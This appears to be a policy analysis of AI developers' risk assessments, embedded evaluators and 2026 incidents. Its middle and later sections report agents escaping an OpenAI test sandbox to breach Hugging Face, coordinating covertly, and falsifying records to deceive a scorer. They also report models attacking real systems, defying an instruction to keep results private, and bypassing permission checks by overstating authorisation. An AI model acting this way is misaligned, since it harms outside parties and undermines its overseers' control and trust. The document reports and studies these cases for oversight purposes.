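The first area is monitoring of internal agents. Evaluators would check how much activity the monitors cover, how accurately they recognise harmful behaviour and whether anyone reviews the warnings in time. High coverage figures can be misleading. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, yet its monitors for written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the July breach.

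Evaluators would also examine security controls and permissions, which should restrain an agent when monitoring fails. They could have a capable model try to escape from a sandbox, or check whether agents can get passwords and computing power that their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues don't know of anyone having tried this kind of assessment. It may be the hardest kind to arrange, because the details would help an attacker.

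The remaining area is alignment, including how it changes during training. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Other warning signs can appear during training and then stop being visible, so evaluators would need saved versions of the model from several stages. They would also judge whether today's alignment methods are likely to work on models expected in three, six and twelve months.

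Charnock and colleagues' other six questions apply to any embedded assessment, whatever it covers.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| How do evaluators gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes; scheduled reviews only as a stopgap |
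| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body; eventually a government if that fails |

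The paper also recommends that evaluators keep editorial control. A developer could remove sensitive information but not a finding that was merely embarrassing. METR's pilot with the four companies fell short of this standard in several ways, including by letting companies leave silently, although the paper mentions exit clauses as one way to reassure nervous developers.

METR's assessment focuses on internal use, with one exception. As part of the work on alignment, METR suggests that evaluators could search both internal and external traffic for signs of misaligned behaviour. This would begin to cover the external use that the assessment left out.

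### The pledges so far

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

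Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, from Tom's Guide, mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

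The arrangement with METR is closer to what Charnock and colleagues proposed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has six members and has company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge these publicly.

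Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Even METR's team can't see the models' architecture, which may matter because METR's earlier argument about monitoring relied partly on architectural information from the companies.

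OpenAI's first phase, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there, examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro reports that Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

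Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's statement that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed, and objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether the company follows its safety commitments. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

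Employees may also hesitate to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is correct, the dismissals make work harder for evaluators who depend on candid conversations with employees.

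The new arrangements mostly keep METR's narrow focus on internal use. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its initial assessments concentrate on training and internal use. SecureBio's review at Anthropic covers weapons risks, which include misuse by outsiders. But NDTV reports that METR's team can't see customer data, so the evaluators with the most access can't do what Charnock and colleagues suggested and search customers' traffic for misaligned behaviour.

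## The 2026 testing incidents: unreleased models that harmed outsiders

METR's four-company assessment covered agents doing practical work for their developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, and Hugging Face had no part in that test. The breach is therefore a way to check whether dividing risk into internal and external use leaves anything out.

### The breach of Hugging Face

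The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters and standing instructions that customers' versions have. It also left out "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. The only remaining protections for outsiders were the sandbox and the company's security monitoring.

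Two models took part. The main one was a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with safeguards.

The sandbox had been failing for weeks. In May, agents in training that couldn't get a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By the end of the month, some had used the service to reach the internet. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the service failed under the agents' activity, and staff then found that agents had taken administrator-level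 control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they got from one of these programs to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account on another company's platform.

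Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own tests until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and 12 days after the agents had got back onto the internet. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who worked at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent took on the role of coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth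 of all the assignments on the board.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the tasks. METR found that they had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the board, but expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. (The scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.)

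METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. The difference matters because, in METR's account, the agents copied answers and also tried to deceive the system that was judging them.

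None of this shows that the agents wanted to do damage. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

METR's investigation has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the text notes every important removal. The records were so long that METR had AI agents read much of them, and it says such agents are often unreliable. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and responded to the breach, so the public has only the company's account of the missed warnings. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs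 reinforced the behaviour, and to assess whether the planned fixes would work.

OpenAI has found part of the explanation in how the agents were trained. Agents had sometimes gone out of bounds to finish a task and been rewarded for it, and the rate of this behaviour rose over one of the training runs that produced the main model. The agents that set up the July message board had also trained during the weeks when an earlier board existed.

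OpenAI then measured how often a model would attack systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and instructions that accompany OpenAI's products. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests. If the result is right, the same weights may be far more likely to attempt harm in a test than when customers use them, and the invented example earlier was too simple in assuming the same chance of an attempt in every setting.

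### Other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic with evaluations, had built the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions.

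In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its website shared a name with the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but that did not make it stop.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

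The remaining run involved a research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's online application, but stopped on its own when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

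Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A trial of a few hundred runs would probably have included no such failures, but developers now run so many of these tests that rare failures will occur before release.

OpenAI's other case that month happened during internal deployment and involved the long-running model to which it had paused access. Transformer reports that, in one of the failures that led to the pause, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The obvious victim was OpenAI, since the results were its own. The company improved the safeguards and returned the model to internal use, but did not disclose the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened.

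There may be many more such cases. The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had disclosed 27 of these incidents publicly, and that the alleged cases involve the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, among others. No court has tested the claims, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it attacked anyone successfully. OpenAI told CBS News that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

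The table also includes the September escape from OpenAI's training sandbox, in which the agent used an outside chatbot.

| Incident | Stage | Outsiders affected | Had the company released the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | Testing | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and the owner of a storage account | Main model: no. GPT-5.6 Sol: yes, with safeguards, by August 2026 |
| OpenAI, results posted on GitHub | Internal deployment | None identified | No |
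| Anthropic, attack on a company with the same name | Testing | The company and anyone described in its data | Opus 4.7: yes |
| Anthropic, malicious package | Testing | Owners of 15 systems, including a security company | Mythos 5: yes, to selected customers |
| Anthropic, scan of 9,000 targets | Testing | One company with an online application | No |
| OpenAI, September escape | Training | The operator of a chatbot | No |

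In four of these cases, models attacked outsiders' systems during testing. Customers could also use three of the five models involved, but with safeguards that were removed for the tests. Whether a model has been released is therefore a poor guide to the danger it poses. A list that left out unreleased models would have missed part of the problem, as would one that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 only in the form customers use.

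### What earlier analyses covered

Anthropic's lists of pathways for Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and the Mythos models did not include a model attacking an unconnected company during a test. The closest pathway was self-exfiltration, which begins inside a developer and continues outside it, as the July breach did. But Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three incidents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running on OpenAI's computers. Evidence that a model can't steal its own weights would therefore not have ruled out the attack on Hugging Face.

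Anthropic's definition of harm also fit these incidents poorly. Its April report on Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes". By Anthropic's account, its models mostly believed that the real systems were part of the exercise, so much of what they did would count as an honest mistake. The four Opus 4.7 runs are harder to classify this way because the model continued after recognising that the company was real, although in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

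METR came closer in its assessment of the four companies. It had identified the likely motive, getting through a task that was too hard, and had judged that agents could not hide a large operation from an active investigation. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days, but nobody at OpenAI was investigating them on the scale METR had in mind, so this doesn't contradict METR's conclusion. It does show how much that conclusion depended on there being an active investigation. METR had also not asked about the safety of outsiders during tests.

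OpenAI's closest rule was in its *Preparedness Framework* and concerned models still under development. If such a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, the company will "require safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans". This would cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The corresponding rule for the lower "High" level concerns deployment.

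A company often needs tests to find out which level a model has reached, so a safeguard that becomes compulsory only after a model has shown Critical ability may come too late to protect people from the test that first reveals it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is broader and includes both cyber offence and loss of control among the risks it covers. A breach during testing could fall under either category, but the categories alone don't specify what sequence of events to look for or who should watch for it.

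### Between internal and external use

An analysis of internal deployment normally covers what a model could do while working for its developer. The main dangers are corrupted research, stolen weights and hidden jobs on the company's computers, so the developer is usually the first victim. The evidence also tends to come from models doing this internal work. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly in agents that wrote code for the company, and less in research such as training and testing, so an accurate account of how well it supervised its coding agents would have revealed little about ExploitGym.

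An analysis of external deployment covers what customers might ask a model to do, what they might connect it to and how well the developer's filters would restrain it. It leaves out models that no customer can use and covers models on sale with their safeguards switched on. The people at risk are customers and those they deal with. Hugging Face became a victim through a test that it had no say in and didn't know was taking place, rather than through being a customer or dealing with one.

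A developer could stretch either category to include testing. Transformer treated the breach as a problem of internal deployment, which is reasonable if the term means any use before release. But a developer that stretches the term without changing its analysis will rely on the wrong evidence. An attack on another computer is a sign that something has gone wrong in ordinary work, but in a hacking test the developer has told the model to attack, so an attempt is close to certain. The risk in a test is that the model will choose a target outside the exercise, and good behaviour on office tasks is weak evidence that it won't.

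In Anthropic's case, the test environment belonged to a partner, and neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic would not have found it by analyzing its own offices or studying its customers.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy could also leave such a model out of a risk report, because the company must include an internal model only if it judges the model much riskier than earlier ones. But a research model can harm outsiders during a test without being exceptionally capable. Claude broke into the three organisations with basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords.

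### Was this only a failure of isolation?

Anthropic interprets its own incidents differently, as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools.) On this view, the companies needed to check that the sandbox was closed, not to write a better list of risks. California makes a partly similar argument in its complaint, where it dismisses talk of rogue AI and blames OpenAI for using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

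This view has considerable merit. A sealed sandbox would have prevented every attack on outsiders in the table, whatever the developer had written in its risk report. The damage was also far smaller than the catastrophes these reports cover, and far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A developer could have published a sound estimate of catastrophic risk in June and still suffered this breach in July.

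The explanation fits Anthropic's incidents fairly well. The connection was open by accident, the models had false information about it, and one of them stopped when it realised its mistake. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But the open connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs. Anthropic accepts that developers need to change how they model the threat from agents in test environments, including those that contain nothing sensitive.

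OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had. By November, OpenAI was saying that a sandbox alone could not reliably contain highly capable models, according to IT之家.

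A risk analysis should also examine isolation. An event tree for a hacking test would start with an agent escaping the sandbox and show, at each branch, what could stop it next. In July, it would have shown few safeguards, because OpenAI had switched off the filters and auto-review and wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to training and testing, and estimates that the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's own estimate benefits from hindsight, but it concerns a safeguard that the company already used elsewhere.

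A written pathway might also have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff saw agents using an internal service to communicate and let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board, even after the failure of 4 July. If an analysis had named communication between isolated agents as a step towards an escape, they would have had a reason to stop the run, though they might still have let it continue. California alleges that OpenAI also failed to follow policies it already had, and listing more risks would not fix that.

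The September escape is more evidence that isolation alone isn't enough, because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. California says that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, the monitoring worked, but OpenAI had no quick way to act on it.

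## Anthropic's company-wide reports of 2026: an internal-only model and contractor access

A risk analysis that starts from one model can easily overlook a partner's test environment or a contractor's account. In 2026, Anthropic began publishing reports that cover the whole company and its main models, which gave it a better chance of noticing such gaps. But its February report missed that tens of thousands of contractors had been able to chat with Claude for months while its filters against weapons misuse were off. Anthropic disclosed this in August and raised its estimate of the risk in February.

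### What version 3 of the policy changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to safeguards that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

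Because Anthropic makes fewer firm promises in the policy, outsiders depend more on what it publishes about its risks. Each company-wide report must cover at least four risks. People with basic technical training might use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons. Well-funded teams might use one to develop new weapons, with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19. A misaligned model might commit sabotage in a high-stakes setting. Models that automate research might speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including AI itself.

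Anthropic doesn't publish a company-wide report with every release. System cards and separate analyses, such as the April one on Mythos Preview, update the assessment between reports. The current rules require an update when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. They also require one within 30 days of the company deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do.

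Because the periodic reports assess all the models at once, they should reveal small increases in risk that have added up over several system cards. The policy also requires each report to discuss noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards differed from what the previous report described, and whether the company's decisions since that report to start using important internal models still look reasonable.

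### The February report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assessed the company's activities as a whole. Anthropic said it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally, but most of the analysis concerned two models.

| Risk | Models examined most closely | February rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
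| Automated research and development | Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The chapter on sabotage largely repeated the argument for Opus 4.6 described earlier, with the same eight pathways, so it covered use by rival developers and governments. It also briefly assessed a version of Opus 4.6 that refused fewer requests, and Claude Gov, a government version of Sonnet 4.5.

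Anthropic chose two models for known weapons because it had two levels of protection. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model at the higher level, where filters block dangerous requests, staff manually vet users who get exemptions, and extra security protects the model weights. Sonnet 4, which knew noticeably less biology and chemistry, was the most capable at the lower level, where the protections were little more than training to refuse harmful requests and a channel for reporting flaws.

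This is a sensible way to shorten the work, since the most capable model at each level can represent the weaker ones. But it assumes that everyone who uses a powerful model is also subject to the stronger protections. The analysis did not cover a case like the contractors', in which people Anthropic had not vetted had access to a powerful model with its filters off.

### METR's review of the chapter on automated research

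Automated research is mostly an internal risk for now, because developers are the ones who use their models to build better models. Anthropic is concerned that fast progress could upset the balance of power between or within countries, or lead to catastrophe if the AI systems doing the research had dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its "very low" rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

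METR's other main objection, which a larger survey would not have addressed, was that Anthropic had overlooked what might happen before full automation. Models could greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work, and that could also lead to the harms Anthropic described.

The policy's definition of its threshold shows how large this earlier effect could be. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a major cause. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, making training nine times as effective. Two normal years' progress in one year would make it 81 times as effective. Progress at one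 and a half times the normal rate would make it 27 times as effective, which is three times the usual gain but still below the threshold.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR had tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. A lack of such reports is reassuring only if outsiders can use the model.

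METR published two editions of its review and recommends the one on Anthropic's original text. The other edition accounts for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but METR still found the support inadequate.

### What a coverage date leaves out

A company-wide report describes the situation on its coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It may include later information, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that this information is complete.

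The delay can be much longer than 30 days. If Anthropic released a model the day after a coverage date, the first report to cover it might not appear for seven months, because the current report would come out after 30 days and the next one six months later. The rule on updates shortens this delay for a model that is much more capable than its predecessors. For an internal model, however, the 30-day limit on an update starts when Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks, which may be some time after staff begin to use it.

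Anthropic appears to have begun using an early version of Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February, the day version 3 took effect, while the February report described Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model. On 7 April, Anthropic published a system card describing "a striking leap" in Mythos Preview's scores on many benchmarks. If the February date is right, the company's latest public ratings covered a clearly weaker model for six weeks. The ratings could have been sound for Opus 4.6, but an outsider reading them in March would have learned little about the model that mattered most to the risk inside Anthropic.

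Anthropic took the full 30 days allowed to publish the August report, which has a coverage date of 15 July and came out on 14 August. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised one of its ratings because of recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, so Anthropic considered information from after the coverage date. It could have followed the policy and left those disclosures for the next report.

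### Model 2

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers two models that Anthropic had not released. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes much of its argument. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely, even internally. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 but isn't slowing AI development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

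Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. It scored about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capability index, with a wide margin of error, and thezvi estimates that such a gain represents only about a month of progress. But in a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The research test is more relevant to internal risk, since a model that stands in for researchers will get more responsibility and access.

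Anthropic assessed Model 2 together with its other current models. It applied the same general argument about misalignment and the same eight pathways, and relied partly on Model 2 being a smaller jump in capability than Mythos Preview had been. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not put Model 2 through its full set of pre-release tests. Fewer tests may be reasonable for a model that no customer will use, because many of those tests concern what customers might ask for. But tests of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work are at least as important for an internal model.

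The policy's rule on internal models probably required Anthropic to include Model 2, because the previous company-wide report had covered nothing more powerful than Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was already well beyond that. But if Anthropic next built a Model 3 that was only slightly riskier than Model 2, it could use that model internally without covering it in the next report, as long as it didn't use it for large-scale autonomous research. Several small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Risk reports correct this problem for released models, because they must cover all of them, but they don't fully correct it for internal models.

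Keeping a model internal reduces risk from the two external pathways, because rivals and governments can't rely on a model they don't have. But calling a model "internal" doesn't specify who can use it, as the contractor case shows.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The argument behind the new rating is more formal than in February. thezvi reports that Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that only particular circumstances would trigger. For each kind, it then considers three factors:

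Risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic argues that its models are bad at acting covertly, and that training or tests would very probably have revealed a model that was misaligned across many situations. The company is less confident about misalignment that only certain circumstances trigger, but expects to catch most of it before it leads to catastrophe. thezvi objects that the trigger might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, so this kind could be at least as dangerous as the broader kind. He adds that if models were better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, several other parts of its argument would fail too.

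According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company chose "low" instead because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Doubt about an argument can raise a risk estimate even if nobody has found a mistake in the argument. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. If the company is 98% sure of the argument, the overall risk is about 0.2%. If the incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the overall risk rises to about 0.6%, mostly from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

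Anthropic had good reason to be less sure. Its argument depends on noticing misbehaviour, but it hadn't noticed its models' three break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure led it to search old records, a failure thezvi emphasises. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's test, as Anthropic later noted. These incidents showed that Anthropic could be wrong about what its models were doing, though they didn't show that a model was pursuing a catastrophe.

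Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft report, giving it access to internal messages, documents and code and asking whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it. Mythos 5 wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and said that Anthropic could have described in general terms an incident that the company had redacted entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review is a useful check for omissions, but a model from the same family as those under assessment can't independently review their alignment, as Mythos 5 acknowledged.

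System cards have continued to update the assessment. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5.

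### Comparing the February and August ratings

The two sets of ratings do not cover quite the same things. The February chapter on sabotage included innocent mistakes, while the August chapter, like the April report on Mythos Preview, covered only misalignment. Anthropic defines a model's computation as misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the principles Anthropic sets for Claude.

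So the rating rose even though the definition had narrowed, and the increase may understate how much Anthropic's view changed. thezvi thinks the narrower definition misses too much, because most of the damage around the Hugging Face breach was a side effect of agents trying to finish their tasks. He also finds it odd that the report doesn't include cyberattacks among its main risks, although incidents in cybersecurity tests changed its misalignment rating.

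In May, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new weapons to follow the threat more closely. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people build such weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says that the company's models may significantly help relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the main danger better, since a lack of experts holds back most such projects. But someone who knew only whether a model had crossed the threshold would get a different answer under the old wording.

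Anthropic's February rating for automated research was "very low", so if the August rating is "low", this risk went up too. Even close readers of the reports can miss such changes. The cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the rating "stays at" low, with less conviction than before because Anthropic's best tests no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic says that AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

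### How an internal setting reached 50,000 outsiders

The contractors who rate models' answers usually work through websites known as human feedback platforms. Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when it first released models that needed its stronger protections against weapons misuse, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models. The Next Web reports that the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

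The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Employees sometimes have a good reason to use a model without filters, for example to test what it knows, and the flag kept the system from blocking their requests. When the feedback platforms sent contractors' messages with the same flag, the system treated those messages as internal. The flag also switched off the logging that would have passed suspicious requests to reviewers and might have revealed that the filter was off. To find out later what people had asked, Anthropic had to go back to the raw conversations.

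Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, such as a position in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model.

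The number of people matters because dangerous intentions are rare. If, for illustration, one person in 100,000 would try to misuse a model to make a weapon, the chance of having at least one such person would be about 5% among 5,000 employees and about 39% among 50,000 contractors. The chance would be higher if attackers applied for the work to get access to the model. These figures are only the chance that someone would try, and most who tried would fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

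The contractors' access also fit neither of the routes that Anthropic's policy lists for known weapons, which are a developer's products and stolen weights. The feedback platforms were not products, and the contractors had not stolen anything. The policy does mention contractors, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than products, but under the much higher threshold for automated research. An assessor could have followed the list for known weapons carefully without ever asking who was using the platforms.

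In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The February report had correctly listed as a safeguard that users exempt from the filters were manually vetted, but a much larger group had in effect received the same exemption without that vetting.

### What Anthropic found in the conversations

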